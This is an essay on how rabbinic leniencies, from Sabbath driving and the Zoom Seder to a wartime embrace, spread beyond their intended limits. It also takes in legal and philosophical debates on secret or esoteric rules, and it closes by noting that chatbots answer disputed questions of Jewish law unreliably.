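The American legal philosopher Frederick Schauer defended rules of this sort in *Playing by the Rules* (1991). A restaurant bans dogs because dogs annoy diners. The ban also keeps out a quiet old dog that would annoy nobody. A waiter who admits every dog that seems harmless, Schauer argues, is applying the reason for the rule instead of the rule itself. That gives better results only if he judges dogs well. People who follow a rule accept some wrong results to avoid the errors, delay and favouritism that come with judging every case. The rule also settles in advance who has the power to judge.

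This is close to the argument for "no distinctions". Schauer also saw that a rule-maker can have good reasons to want everyone to obey a rule, even when a particular person has no good reason of her own to obey it. The barren widow is in that position. But Jewish law gives her a reason that a restaurant cannot give its customers, because obeying the sages is itself a religious duty.

The objection is that an eighty-year-old woman has to wait because other women are unreliable. Her wait doesn't protect any child, and three months may be a large part of the time she has left with her new husband. Defenders of the rule don't really dispute this. Their case depends on the burden being small and shared by everyone, and Schauer himself thought a rule should yield when the reasons against it are strong enough.

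Another rule causes some couples much greater hardship. Jewish law forbids a couple to have sex during the wife's menstrual period and, by a later stringency, for seven further days without bleeding. Klapper explains in *May the Humra Di’R. Zeira be Relaxed in Cases of Halakhic Infertility?* that for a small percentage of women, this wait lasts past the days on which they could conceive. In 1950 Feinstein wrote that people had asked him more than twenty times in a few years whether such women could skip the seven days. Without a dispensation, they could have children only by artificial insemination.

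## Driving in 1950, video in 2020, a soldier's embrace in 2023: did the limits hold?

In 1950, the year Feinstein wrote about those women, the Conservative movement's law committee allowed Jews who lived too far from their synagogue to drive there on the Sabbath, a question that affected far more people. Orthodox rabbis in Israel later gave two other limited permissions, for a Passover meal by video in 2020 and for a soldier's embrace in 2023. All three rulings became public immediately, so only their conditions could keep people from doing more than the rabbis meant to allow.

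### The drive to synagogue

After the Second World War, millions of American Jews moved to suburbs that depended on the car. Joselit's *In the Driver's Seat* describes Conservative rabbis facing many empty seats in their new sanctuaries while their congregants shopped or played golf. The rabbis wanted people to come to services but not to drive on the Sabbath. Ira Eisenstein demanded that his colleagues choose between the two. Jacob Agus said that their task was to save Jews, not Jewish law.

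Agus wrote the majority's responsum with Morris Adler and Theodore Friedman. It recommends leaving the car at home, because this keeps the day restful and the family together. But it holds that if a family lives beyond reasonable walking distance, driving to services does not violate the Sabbath and "shall be deemed an expression of loyalty to our faith".

Fine and Leff (2023) explain in *Electric Cars on Shabbat* that the three rabbis treated the car's use of electricity as a breach of rabbinic law only, which a rabbi may set aside for the sake of a commandment. The engine was harder to permit, since the Torah forbids lighting a fire on the Sabbath. The rabbis argued that this ban covers fire for cooking, heat, light or ashes, whereas a driver wants only to move and has no use for the heat. They held that the ban on such an unwanted by-product could also be set aside for a commandment.

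The permission covered only driving to synagogue and back, without stopping on the way. The responsum also said that its programme was not valid "for all Jews for all times and for all places", and that a local rabbi might find the leniency unnecessary. *The Conservative driving teshuvot* (elfsdh, 2005), a blogger's study of the text, calls it an emergency measure. The permission came with a campaign to bring back candles, blessings and study, and to discourage shopping and housework, in the hope that Jews would eventually stop working on the Sabbath altogether.

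The responsum compared congregants to a child in the Talmud who grows up in captivity among gentiles and never learns what the Sabbath is. The blogger noticed that anyone who knows enough to understand the permission is too learned to use it. He concluded that the responsum was really meant for rabbis, who needed to be able to invite people to services without feeling like hypocrites.

Ben Zion Bokser, who dissented, predicted that travel "would become regular, continuous", and that people would then find it hard to tell one kind of trip from another. He also suspected that many people who said they had to drive could have walked, because they walked farther on an ordinary stroll. He did not want rabbis to turn drivers away, but he also did not want to relieve the drivers' guilt, which might bring some of them back to observance. JTA's *Young Israel Voices Charges Against Conservative Judaism*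 reported that the National Council of Young Israel, an Orthodox body, accused Conservative leaders of abolishing the Sabbath laws.

### Holding the line on paper

The campaign did little to change how most Conservative Jews spent the Sabbath, and within about ten years the committee was asking its rabbis what to do about travel. One question was whether people might drive to a synagogue other than their own for a bar mitzvah, a boy's coming-of-age service. Slightly more than half of the rabbis whose replies Joselit sampled saw nothing wrong with it. The committee refused to extend the permission. In a 1961 statement quoted by Goodman (1988), it said that the permission "does not include travel for other ends", and certainly not social or recreational trips.

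Goodman's own responsum, which the committee adopted by eleven votes to two, concerned the *mohel*, who performs circumcisions. In Jewish law, circumcision on the eighth day overrides the Sabbath, so he seemed to have a better claim to drive than someone going to pray. Goodman argued that a circumcision, unlike Sabbath prayers, can wait until Sunday. He also feared that people who saw a mohel arrive by car would conclude that even their religious leaders thought little of the Sabbath. But if the family held the circumcision in their synagogue after the service, a local mohel could drive there to pray and then perform it.

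In Israel the movement's rabbis withdrew the leniency. A man in Petah Tikvah asked whether he and his wife could drive to a Conservative synagogue in another town, because the Orthodox ones made her feel inferior. David Golinkin answered in *Riding to the Synagogue on Shabbat* (Responsa for Today) that they could not. He accepted that the 1950 responsum, by its own terms, addressed a particular situation, and found that this situation did not exist in Israel, where few people worked on the Sabbath and every neighbourhood had a synagogue. He also invoked the principle of "no distinctions", under which even an elderly widow must wait before remarrying. He wrote that if rabbis allow driving to synagogue, people will think they may drive anywhere, as had happened in America.

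He advised the couple to found a synagogue, move house, or walk to an Orthodox synagogue. This does little to address the wife's complaint, since she had already rejected the last option and the other two could take years.

American leaders came to share some of his regret. In 2003 Ismar Schorsch, the head of the movement's main seminary, called the 1950 decision a "mistake" that had given up on the idea of living near a synagogue. In The Forward's *Conservative Head Calls Sabbath-Driving Rule a ‘Mistake’*, Jerome Epstein, who ran the movement's congregational body, said that worshippers had wrongly taken the ruling as permission to drive everywhere. Rela Mintz Geffen, a co-author of a history of the movement, disagreed with Schorsch. She thought that without the ruling people would still have driven, but felt guilty. Gerald Wolpe, a retired rabbi, also disagreed. He recalled that his synagogue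 followed its members to the suburbs in 1976 and grew at once from 950 families to about 1,500. He credited the permission to drive with bringing 400 or 500 people to services each week instead of almost no one.

Nobody in this argument had counted how many people drove to the shops because they thought a committee had allowed it. Joselit's rabbis were complaining about cars before 1950, so the responsum cannot have started the habit, but it does seem to have changed what people believed the movement taught. The concession was for people who could not walk, yet *A New Responsum on the Sabbath* (Schwartz and Weiner, 2023) reports that members who want to stop driving meet resistance from family and friends. A typical reply is "But you must know that the Conservative Movement lets you drive on Shabbat!"

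The seminary bars its rabbinical students from travelling by car on the Sabbath, according to Jewish Louisville's *Conservative rabbis endorse use of electric cars on Shabbat*. Rav was lenient with his students and strict with the crowd, and the Conservative movement has ended up doing the opposite. This is consistent with the responsum's own reasoning, because rabbinical students have learned what the Sabbath is.

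### Two answers about electric cars

On 19 June 2023 the committee approved two contradictory responsa about electric cars. Schwartz and Weiner's, which passed by eleven votes to five, forbids driving on the Sabbath, whatever powers the car, except to protect life, health or safety. They read the 1950 responsum as an attempt to revive the Sabbath, and one that never gave every Jew permission to drive. They still ask observant members to regard others who drive to synagogue as showing loyalty, and do not expect attitudes to change even within a hundred years.

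David Fine and Barry Leff, who won by ten votes to six, renew the 1950 permission and widen it. An electric car burns no fuel, so it needs only the easier of the two leniencies. They allow driving one for anything in the spirit of the day, such as seeing friends or visiting a park or a museum, as long as nobody spends money. They are stricter about distance and carrying, which the 1950 paper did not cover. They limit a trip to about eight miles beyond the edge of town and tell drivers to leave their wallets locked in the car.

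The drive to a friend's house, which the committee had ruled out in 1961, thus became permissible for owners of electric cars. Fine and Leff add in a footnote that they would support the same for petrol cars, but their ruling does not address that question. Bokser's forecast that one trip would lead to another looks fairly accurate here, although the change took seventy-three years and depended on electric cars.

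Three committee members voted for both responsa. One of them, Elliot Dorff, explained in *Concurring Opinion for the Two Teshuvot on Driving Electric Cars on Shabbat* (2023) that the two address different circumstances and audiences. He himself has avoided driving on the Sabbath since his teens. His vote makes sense if a rabbi gives each person the responsum that suits them, but both are on the same website, so a congregant who wants to drive can choose the more permissive one.

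### A Seder on the screen

The Seder is the meal on the first night of Passover at which families retell the exodus from Egypt. In spring 2020 the Israeli government banned visits to relatives because of the coronavirus, and many old people faced the evening alone. In late March, fourteen Sephardic rabbis signed a letter allowing families to join elderly relatives by video. Dunner (2020), in *The Zoom Seder Controversy*, traces the letter to an association that rabbis mainly of Moroccan origin had founded two years earlier to oppose religious extremism.

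JTA's *Some Orthodox rabbis in Israel approve use of video conference for seder* reports that the permission was "for emergency times only". The family had to start the call before the holiday began and leave it running until the following night, so nobody would switch anything on or off. The rabbis compared a lonely grandparent to a patient who is not in danger but may still receive treatment on the Sabbath, according to *Sephardi rabbis approve Passover seder by ZOOM* (2020).

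Israel's Chief Rabbinate rejected the letter within days. According to JTA's *Videoconference seders are taboo, Israel's Chief Rabbinate says*, the Rabbinate agreed that loneliness is painful and suggested a video call before the holiday started, but said that desecrating the holiday is allowed only to save a life. Many of the fourteen signatories removed their names once the letter became public. Kimmy Caplan, who studies Orthodox movements, told AFP that Orthodox rabbis typically refuse to bend the law to accommodate a social situation.

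The two sides may have been closer than this suggests. Jewish News' *Top rabbis in Israel allow ‘Zoom Pesach’ in unprecedented virus ruling* reports that the letter aimed to keep elderly relatives from feeling they had to attend in person. In April 2020 a grandmother who went to her family's table risked catching a disease that could kill her. If a video call kept her at home, it protected her life as well as her spirits. The comparison with a patient who is not in danger leaves out the risk to her life.

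Some of the support for the letter did not depend on an emergency. *May we celebrate Passover using Zoom* (2021) points out that many Moroccan sages allow people to turn lights on and off on a holiday, when the law on fire is looser than on the Sabbath. Ben Zion Uziel, the first Sephardic chief rabbi of the State of Israel, agreed. His student David Chelouche spent a year studying electricity with engineers and scientists before reaching the same conclusion in a forty-page ruling. For anyone who follows these rabbis, the holiday itself is a weak objection to a video call in any year. The signatories may have added the emergency to reassure everyone else, but critics attacked the letter anyway.

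The question came up again before Passover 2021, but there is little sign that Orthodox families made a habit of video Seders. This is surely partly because most people would rather eat together and did not want to keep the exception once they could visit. A car, by contrast, is as convenient after an emergency as during one. The letter's argument would still apply to a widow who lives alone and has no one to visit, and the rabbis did not explain why her loneliness should count for less in a normal year.

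Among Conservative Jews, online attendance did last. In *Mai Beinayhu*, a joint comparison of the two electric-car rulings, Fine, Leff and colleagues (2023) estimate that a synagogue of 500 to 1,000 families may have 50 or 60 people present on a Sabbath and perhaps the same number watching online. Those viewers were not relying on the letter from Israel, but they show what can happen when people can watch from home instead of making a journey they did not much want to make.

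### An embrace before battle

Yoni Rosensweig is an Orthodox rabbi in Beit Shemesh, Israel, known for his work on mental health. On 7 October 2023, the first day of the war with Hamas, someone asked him whether a man leaving to fight could hug his wife goodbye on a day when the menstrual laws forbid sex. Couples who keep these laws avoid touching each other at all on those days.

Rosensweig wrote on Facebook that the couple could embrace, provided that it was for comfort only. He wrote that neither spouse could have a greater emotional need than this hug. The Forward's *Israeli rabbis are issuing guidance about how to adjust Jewish law* reports that he then spent days defending himself against people who asked how he could contradict mainstream opinion.

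Other rabbis relaxed rules that week with much less trouble. The Chief Rabbinate told people to keep phones and radios on during the Sabbath to hear rocket warnings, and rabbis let the national airline fly on the Sabbath for the first time since 1982, to bring in reservists and medics. Nearly all of these rulings relied on the need to save lives, whereas Rosensweig relied on a couple's feelings, the kind of reason the Chief Rabbinate had refused to accept for the Seder.

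After several days he wrote a second post to end the argument. He said he was impressed that most people had not waited for his ruling. Some had hugged and some had not, and he thought this made sense because at such a moment "you do not call the rabbi".

This reply is humane, but it defends the ruling awkwardly. If couples were right to decide for themselves, it is unclear what the ruling added, or why it needed a condition. Perhaps the best case for the ruling is that it helped couples who had already decided. A woman who had hugged her husband at the door could now read that she had done nothing wrong, and one who had held back out of duty might hug him the next time he left.

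His condition is probably as effective as a condition can be. Only the couple know what kind of embrace it was, so no rabbi or neighbour could enforce it, but a man on his way to his unit has little opportunity to abuse it. The occasion is harder to limit. A reservist who comes home on leave has to say goodbye again, and a wife may need comfort just as badly before an operation or after a parent's death. The post did not deal with those cases, and a reader could easily extend its reasoning to them.

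If Rosensweig had replied only to the person who asked, there might have been no backlash, but his answer would have reached just one of the many couples parting that day.

### Private answers and public archives

Decisors can also give a lenient answer and ask the questioner to keep it to himself. Such answers are hard to study. Historians learn mainly about the requests that someone ignored, so they may overestimate how often secrecy fails.

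A commenter on elfsdh's blog described an Orthodox synagogue that had never, as far as she could recall, said that anyone may drive there, but had a large car park and non-Jewish staff to direct the traffic on the High Holidays. The synagogue neither instructs people to drive nor corrects those who do, which is the lowest step of the scale in Ta'anit. The blogger thought the Conservative movement should have settled for something like this. Such an approach leaves no text for anyone to misquote, but it also gives no guidance to a driver who wants to break the Sabbath as little as possible.

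Schwartz and Weiner describe two Orthodox decisors who differed over inviting people who would drive on the Sabbath. Moshe Feinstein forbade a synagogue to organise children's services if it knew that parents would drive the children there. He asked whether prayer was more important to teach than the Sabbath. Moshe Shternbuch, who opposed the Safed divorce, encouraged an observant son to invite his secular parents for the Sabbath even though they would probably drive. He compared the son to a surgeon, who does not sin by wounding a patient. The two may not have disagreed much, because a synagogue programme addresses everybody, while the son was inviting two people he knew and hoped to influence.

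Both answers appeared in print, where strangers could apply them to other families. Now a private exchange can become public within hours. When Israelis sent home-cooked food to the army in 2023, Avraham Stav, a rabbi serving in the artillery, wrote on Facebook that soldiers could rely on a handwritten note saying that it was kosher, unless they had reason to suspect ignorance or disdain. He then consulted Asher Weiss, one of Israel's leading decisors, and reported the reply as "Of course." Readers can cite Weiss's authority without knowing exactly what Stav asked him.

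Some rabbis respond by publishing their conditions in full. People often write privately to Schwartz and Weiner saying they know it is better to walk but have to travel, and want to limit the damage. Their responsum gives everyone the advice they would otherwise send individually. For those who have to travel, they consider a bicycle best, and a ride booked before the Sabbath or a bus with a season ticket better than driving oneself. They insist they do not want anyone to break even the lesser rules.

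In another wartime example, reported by Israel National News, a rabbi ruled that an elderly woman on an upper floor could not take the lift to a shelter during a rocket alarm on the Sabbath, because she should have moved out beforehand. Shaul David Buchko answered publicly that the law does not require people to leave home to avoid a possible danger. He allowed the elderly, the ill and people with limited mobility to use the lift during an alarm and for the way back, preferably pressing the button with the back of the hand. These conditions are much easier to apply than "for comfort only", since they depend on whether there is an alarm and whether the person can manage the stairs.

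Stating a ruling's conditions in full does not help a reader who finds only one of the rabbi's answers. In July 2017 a man named Yehuda wrote to Michael Abraham's website, shaken by an article that described the Conservative leniency on driving as a temporary emergency ruling. He had always thought the leniency baseless, and now wondered whether anything in the Torah could be uprooted this way. Abraham replied in *Temporary Emergency Ruling in Our Times* that most Conservative rulings do have a significant legal basis. But he added that, as far as he knew, only the ancient high court can suspend a law in this way, though there was room to discuss exceptions, and that a local court very probably cannot.

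This is stricter than Abraham's recorded lectures, in which any court that the public accepts has the power. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been more cautious with a worried stranger than with students taking a whole course. The website does not indicate which. It now carries Yehuda's exchange in an English translation made by GPT-5.4, and it lets visitors search all of Abraham's material in NotebookLM, Google's tool for asking questions about a set of documents. Someone with a problem of her own can therefore get an answer drawn partly from what Abraham told Yehuda.

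## May a rule be kept from the people it governs?

A rabbi today can hardly stop an answer from spreading, and some people would say he never had the right to try, because a woman is entitled to know the rules that govern her life. Lawyers and philosophers have had the same argument about their own rules, and the best-known legal discussion begins by imagining a world in which such rules stay secret.

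### Two soundproof rooms

Wozner took the distinction between conduct rules and decision rules from Meir Dan-Cohen, who traced it to the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. Bentham noticed that "Let no man steal" and an order telling judges to hang convicted thieves are two laws, addressed to different people. Dan-Cohen mentions in a note to *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984) that the rabbis had come to a similar view. According to the legal historian David Daube, they assumed the Torah contains two statutes for every crime, one forbidding it and one fixing the penalty.

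Bentham thought that a law ordering judges to hang thieves implied a law against stealing, because anyone who hears of it will learn not to steal. Dan-Cohen replies that the two laws may differ in content, and that lawmakers have to decide whether they should. He imagines a world in which the public sits in one soundproof room and officials in another. The public hears only conduct rules and the officials hear only decision rules, a condition he calls acoustic separation.

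His main example is duress, as when robbers threaten to kill a bank clerk unless he opens the safe. The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen thought that the law should forbid a crime most emphatically when the temptation to commit it is strongest, which would leave the clerk without an excuse. Others think it unfair to punish a man for giving in to a threat that his judges might not have withstood.

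In the imaginary world, nobody has to choose between these views. The public hears that helping robbers is a crime, and the judges hear that they should not punish people who did it under threat. The clerk resists for as long as he can, and if he gives in, the court lets him go. In the real world, he may have read about the excuse and may open the safe sooner because of it.

Dan-Cohen saw that information would get out even from his imaginary rooms. People might work out the judges' rules by watching who goes free. Judges are also members of the public when they are not judging, and they would still know the rules meant only for judges. In a footnote he wonders about a device at each door that makes people forget what they heard inside.

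### Saying it where few people listen

Real societies do not have soundproof rooms, but Dan-Cohen thinks that some messages are always more likely to reach officials than the public. He calls using this gap selective transmission. A legislature can define an offence vaguely, so that cautious people stay well away from it, and leave the courts to convict only in clear cases. It can also use an ordinary word that lawyers understand in a special sense. Legal Theory Lexicon (2003), a series of short introductions to legal theory, gives the example of the maxim that ignorance of the law is no excuse. People who believe the maxim have a reason to learn the law, but judges could still be lenient to someone who made an honest mistake.

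Dan-Cohen thinks such patterns can arise without anyone designing them. The rabbis in Ta'anit were more deliberate, since they discussed which opinions to leave out of the lecture and give only to people who asked.

An obvious objection is that secret rules conflict with the rule of law. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller describes a king, Rex, who writes a code for deciding his subjects' disputes but keeps it secret. His subjects resent being judged by rules they cannot discover. Fuller held that a legal system must publish its rules and that officials must follow the rules they publish. A court that quietly excuses the clerk seems to violate both conditions.

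Dan-Cohen answers that it matters whether the secret rule is harsher or more lenient than the published one. People rely on published rules to predict what courts will do, and a court that punished them under a harsher secret rule would betray that reliance. But people are unlikely to complain if a court treats them more leniently than they expected. He concludes that selective transmission is compatible with the rule of law, but not that this makes it legitimate, because a practice can pass this test and still leave a moral dilemma.

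This answer works for the clerk, because the court will apply the excuse to him whether or not he has heard of it. The cook with the nicked knife never comes before a court, so she cannot use a permission she has not heard of. That is a real loss to her, although the secrecy has not trapped her into breaking the law, which is the worst thing Rex's code could do to his subjects. The rules for what has already happened are closer to Dan-Cohen's example, since a gardener who has grafted his tree will get the lenient answer about the fruit whether or not he knew of it beforehand.

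### The people who hear anyway

Richard Singer (1986), in *On Classism and Dissonance in the Criminal Law*, doubted that American criminal law works as Dan-Cohen described, and thought that it should not. He pointed out that courts publish their opinions, and that jurors must hear the decision rules to apply them and can tell others afterwards. Career criminals learn the rules whenever the state prosecutes them, and pass them on in prison. He predicted a society of three classes, in which officials and professional criminals know about the leniency and the law-abiding public does not.

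This would defeat the purpose of the secrecy, because the people it was most important to deter would be the first to find out. It would also harm the law's reputation, because people who hear only the harsh version will conclude that the law is far from what they think is fair.

Dan-Cohen had a partial remedy. He wrote that defences such as duress "melt away as soon as one relies upon them", so a man who gave in to a threat because he knew of the excuse usually cannot claim it. Similarly, Rashi's zealot loses his licence to act if he first asks the court, and Karo's cook may not eat the stew if she diluted it on purpose.

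Singer finds the remedy unworkable for duress. A court can rarely prove that a defendant relied on the excuse, so in practice it would have to deny the excuse to anyone who knew about it. He imagines a professor of criminal law who is threatened with death unless she raises a grade. She would lose the defence because she teaches it, although she was as frightened as anyone else. He also doubts that people under a deadly threat stop to consider the law of excuses. Karo's rule avoids these problems because a cook adding stew to a pot has time to think, and her actions show her intention fairly well.

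Singer thought sentencing would have been a better example for Dan-Cohen. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, of murder for killing a companion to eat him. The crime carried the death penalty, but everyone expected them to receive mercy, and they did. In 1936 a Missouri court upheld the manslaughter conviction of a man who had killed a haemophiliac by striking him once on the jaw, not knowing of his condition. His sentence was a fine of $400 and six months in jail, the usual term for assault.

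In both cases the court stated the strict rule openly and the leniency came afterwards, also openly, so anyone who read the newspapers could learn of both. Isserles did much the same with the wedding, publishing the rule, the exception and his reasons. These examples suggest that a legal system can often be firm in general and merciful in particular cases without hiding anything.

Singer also points out that traditional Jewish society wanted every citizen to become learned, so others could join the class of people who knew the hidden rule, unlike that of Rex and his clerks. That counts in the rabbis' favour, though the point is weaker for a labourer in Rav's town who had no time to study.

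### Right only if nobody knows

The philosophical version of the dispute goes back to Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Theirs is the best-known form of consequentialism, the view that acts should be judged by their results. In *The Methods of Ethics* Sidgwick asked whether utilitarians should allow exceptions to ordinary moral rules. He thought that enlightened people could live by refined and complicated rules that would be dangerous for everyone else to use. It might therefore be right to do something in secret, or recommend it privately, that would be wrong to do or recommend openly. Philosophers call this view esoteric morality.

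Sidgwick took the argument further. In an extract on a Pomona College website, he writes that "the doctrine that esoteric morality is expedient should itself be kept esoteric". By publishing this in a book, he left readers with much the same puzzle as the editors of the Talmud did when they wrote down Rav's private opinion.

De Lazari-Radek and the philosopher Peter Singer (not the Singer who criticized Dan-Cohen) defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). A Polish version of the paper, *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013), gives an example for each part of Sidgwick's claim.

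The first example is charity. Suppose that well-off people ought to give the poor everything they can spare. If philosophers say so in public, most people will ignore them, and some may give up on ethics altogether. Asking everyone for a tenth of their income will raise far more. A consequentialist should therefore ask the public for a tenth, give more himself, and reveal the full duty to the rare friend who would live up to it.

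In the second case, an officer teaches a few chosen interrogators how to break a terrorist's resistance, and orders everyone else to treat prisoners humanely. In the third, a soldier with two small children has deserted, which is punishable by life in prison. Few people know, so the general posts him behind the lines, has the file destroyed and orders everyone to keep quiet. The army would suffer if other fathers learned that they could desert without punishment, but they won't find out.

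In the last example, which is the hardest to accept, a surgeon could let a patient die during a difficult brain operation and use his organs to save four others without anyone ever suspecting. The two authors accept that killing the patient would be right if the secrecy were perfect. They add that real surgeons can never be certain of that, and that in practice it is probably better to tell doctors, even in private, that they must never consider it.

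The general's reasoning about deserters is very close to Rav's about food cooked on the Sabbath. Both think a lenient answer won't harm the person in front of them but will do harm once others hear of it. The officer who trains only trusted interrogators resembles Rav choosing his students. The charity example is the reverse, because the public hears the easier rule and the harder one is kept secret. Rabbis did this too when they let people err unwittingly rather than warn them.

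Whoever invents an example also decides how well its secret will be kept. The general can be sure of his one or two witnesses because that is part of the story. Rabbi Akiva, by contrast, could not even keep people from guessing what his teacher had said about leather.

### Government House

The British philosopher Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the residence of a colonial governor. He had in mind officials who live among the people they rule and judge what is good for them by a theory they would never consider explaining to them. The complaint is more about the lasting relation between the two groups than about any one secret. Someone could forgive the general and still not want to live under a class of people who decide how much truth everyone else can handle.

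Other philosophers built openness into morality itself. Kant argued in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that a plan affecting other people's rights is unjust if announcing it would defeat it. A ruler who makes promises to other states but intends to break them whenever it suits his country could not say so, because nobody would rely on him again. The American philosopher John Rawls imagined people agreeing on principles of justice for their society, and required them to choose principles that everyone would know. Bernard Gert, another American philosopher, defined morality as a public system that everyone judged by it can understand.

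De Lazari-Radek and Singer reject definitions that make openness part of what "moral" means, because they exclude too much. Sidgwick asked what an individual ought to do. Under such a definition, the general still has to decide about the deserter, even if his answer can't be called a moral one. Against the charges of paternalism and hypocrisy, De Lazari-Radek and Singer argue that it is hard to maintain that either is wrong in every case.

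They are probably right that a definition cannot settle the matter. But Rawls set his condition because he thought people who have to live under principles should be able to agree to them. Nobody can agree to a rule he is not allowed to hear. Their example of the surgeon illustrates this, since the patient would certainly have refused.

The British philosopher Brad Hooker objects on other grounds. He judges an act by whether it fits the moral code that would have the best results if people generally accepted it. People must be able to know and teach a code they accept, so it has little room for secret exceptions. In *Ideal Code, Real World* he called Sidgwick's proposal paternalistic duplicity and held that it would be wrong even if it did the most good. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that if he rules it out whatever the results, he is no longer a consequentialist.

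In his reply, *Publicity in morality*, Hooker accepts that secret rightness follows from ordinary consequentialism, because that theory also judges blaming, punishing and recommending by their results. He notes that his opponents see strong reasons to support openness in most circumstances. They therefore disagree mainly about a few extreme cases, and about whether the wrongness of deceiving people in those cases depends on the damage it does.

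Even a few cases can do harm, because the public cannot tell which ones they are. The economist Bryan Caplan suspected Peter Singer of telling a noble lie when Singer publicly asked people for less than his principles demand. *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited* reprints part of an interview that Caplan thinks confirms this. Whether or not Caplan is right, a reader who knows the argument about the ten per cent cannot take Singer's public figure at face value. Readers of Maimonides' *Guide* have the same difficulty.

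Sidgwick's idea still attracts philosophers. Voiron and Puumala (2025), in *Climate Esoteric Morality and the Problem of Inconsequentialism*, ask whether it could help with a problem for consequentialism. If no one person's emissions are either necessary or sufficient to cause harm from climate change, consequentialism does not seem to condemn them. A rabbi who feared what would happen if everybody heard that one may sharpen a knife on a festival faced a similar problem.

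*What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality* (Cholbi 2020) calls a moral theory esoteric if, supposing it is true, it gives some people sufficient reason not to believe it and not to use it in deciding what to do. Such a person has evidence for one belief and moral reason to hold another. Jewish law as a whole is not esoteric, since it commands people to study it. But Rav's ruling on the lentils is esoteric, at least for the unlearned, because he thought Rabbi Meir was right and also that they would do better to believe Rabbi Judah.

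### Orders that nobody needs to obey

An authority that hides a permission behind a stricter public rule still assumes that somebody ought to follow the public rule. Wozner asks whether Jewish law might also contain what he calls fictitious commands, which no one needs to follow. An authority issues such a command, and may punish people who disobey it, but cares only that the command exists, because the command gives people a reason to trust the authority.

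He illustrates this with a cancer specialist who prescribes ordinary treatment and also homeopathic pills. A new patient, who is a medical researcher, wonders why. The doctor may believe in the pills. He may think them useless as medicine but good for the morale of patients who believe in them. Or he may think they do nothing, and prescribe them because his patients would otherwise die after leaving him for a healer who offers only homeopathy.

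On the third explanation, the prescription has served its purpose once the patients have heard it, so the researcher may skip the pills at home without defying the doctor, as long as he does not tell the other patients. Wozner adds that the researcher might take them anyway, to avoid having to lie if someone asks.

The doctor may even threaten to stop treating patients who skip the pills, to make his belief look sincere. This part of the example is weak because he prescribes the pills to keep people in treatment, and carrying out the threat would defeat that purpose.

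Wozner applies the model to the sacrifices in the Torah. Maimonides argued in the *Guide* that God commanded them because the Israelites knew no other kind of worship and could not have changed suddenly. He compares such a change to a prophet in his own day telling people to stop praying and fasting and to serve God by thought alone. Most readers take him to mean that the Israelites needed to sacrifice for a time. Wozner suggests that they may have needed only a law about sacrifice, because they would not have trusted a religion without one. On this reading, an Israelite who understood the law's purpose could perhaps have chosen not to sacrifice, if nobody noticed.

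Maimonides accepted that the Torah teaches some useful untruths. He distinguished true beliefs, such as God's unity, from beliefs that society needs, such as the belief that God becomes angry with people who disobey him. Wozner extends this to the belief that all the commandments last for ever. He quotes Joseph Kaspi, a medieval commentator on the *Guide*, who thought that God foresaw times when it would be useful to drop a commandment, but forbade any change because changes would ruin the order of the law.

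Such a theory is hard to disprove. Maimonides' code sets out the laws of sacrifice in detail and says that the Messiah will restore them. Wozner can reply that an author protecting the story would write this, just as the doctor would insist that he believes in the pills. He admits that his reading is speculative and usually impossible to prove. Someone who dislikes a law could persuade himself in the same way that its author never meant him to follow it, and he might be wrong about a law that matters.

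Jewish law has a more open way of keeping a rule that nobody applies. The Torah sentences a stubborn and rebellious son to death. According to one opinion in the Talmud, there never was and never will be such a son, and the law exists so that people may be rewarded for studying it. The rule may still teach respect for parents or deter some sons, but the rabbis who hold this view say plainly that no court will carry it out, so nobody is deceived.

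Wozner notes that many people regard useful lies by a government as a mark of totalitarian rule. He thinks Maimonides would have been more tolerant of such lies, especially from a perfect divine lawgiver, who has no selfish motives. That defence does not cover rabbis, who had judgeships and reputations to protect.

### Silence and misstatement

Kant's test distinguishes between rabbis who otherwise look alike. A rabbi can tell his congregation every week, "I do not lecture on leniencies that depend on your circumstances, so come and ask me," and the policy will still work. If he says, "When I call a thing forbidden, I sometimes believe that it is permitted," people will stop believing his prohibitions, including the real ones. A rabbi who puts off even a private questioner, as Rava did with his knife, is in between. His congregation would learn that he will not always answer, but they could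 still believe what he does tell them.

Hooker's charge of duplicity and Michael Abraham's objection to lying therefore apply mainly to a rabbi who misstates the law. Fuller's demand that laws be published also applies to a rabbi who says nothing. Fuller wanted laws published partly so that people could criticise them, and a congregation cannot criticise an exception, or the rabbi's low opinion of them, without knowing about it. This objection is weaker if people know that exceptions exist and that they may ask about them.

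Williams's complaint applies to Rav, who chose his listeners by whether he trusted them. Even if every word of his lecture was true, he was keeping a rule from people it governed, as in Williams's Government House but on a smaller scale. The complaint does not apply to a rabbi who permits soup to a widow and forbids it to a banker, since he would give the banker the widow's answer if their circumstances were reversed.

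A lecture can also mislead without containing a false statement. De Lazari-Radek and Singer mention a Catholic doctrine called mental reservation, which allows a speaker to complete a misleading sentence silently. A handbook of medical ethics applied it to a feverish patient who asks for his temperature. The nurse may tell him that it is normal, adding to herself that it is normal for someone in his condition. Rav's lecture was easier to defend than the nurse's answer if he only reported Rabbi Judah's opinion. But people came to learn what they should do, and they would have gone home believing that Rav agreed with Rabbi Judah.

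## Exceptions an AI system makes for one user

A rabbi who leaves a leniency out of his lecture can still give it to someone who comes to him, because he can find out who she is and what she needs. Many observant Jews now ask chatbots their questions about Jewish law. NEWSru.co.il, a Russian-language news site in Israel, reports an informal survey that Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University ran in 2025. Of the ultra-Orthodox Jews in the United States who replied, 94 per cent used AI at least once a week, and two-thirds asked it about Jewish law. People who answer surveys about AI probably use it more than others do, but the practice still seems to be common, although one Hasidic group, Skver, banned AI after ChatGPT appeared.

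### What a chatbot does not know about the asker

Mann (2026), a rabbi who answers readers' questions for the Israeli institute Eretz Hemdah, asked three AI models which blessings to say over seven foods. All three were right about the foods with one correct answer, but their answers differed on foods about which authorities disagree. In the full text on Yeshiva.co, he adds that AI may understand one source correctly but miss that most opinions reject it. He would let a scholar who checks everything use AI to find opinions, but thinks it highly irresponsible for most other people to rely on it.

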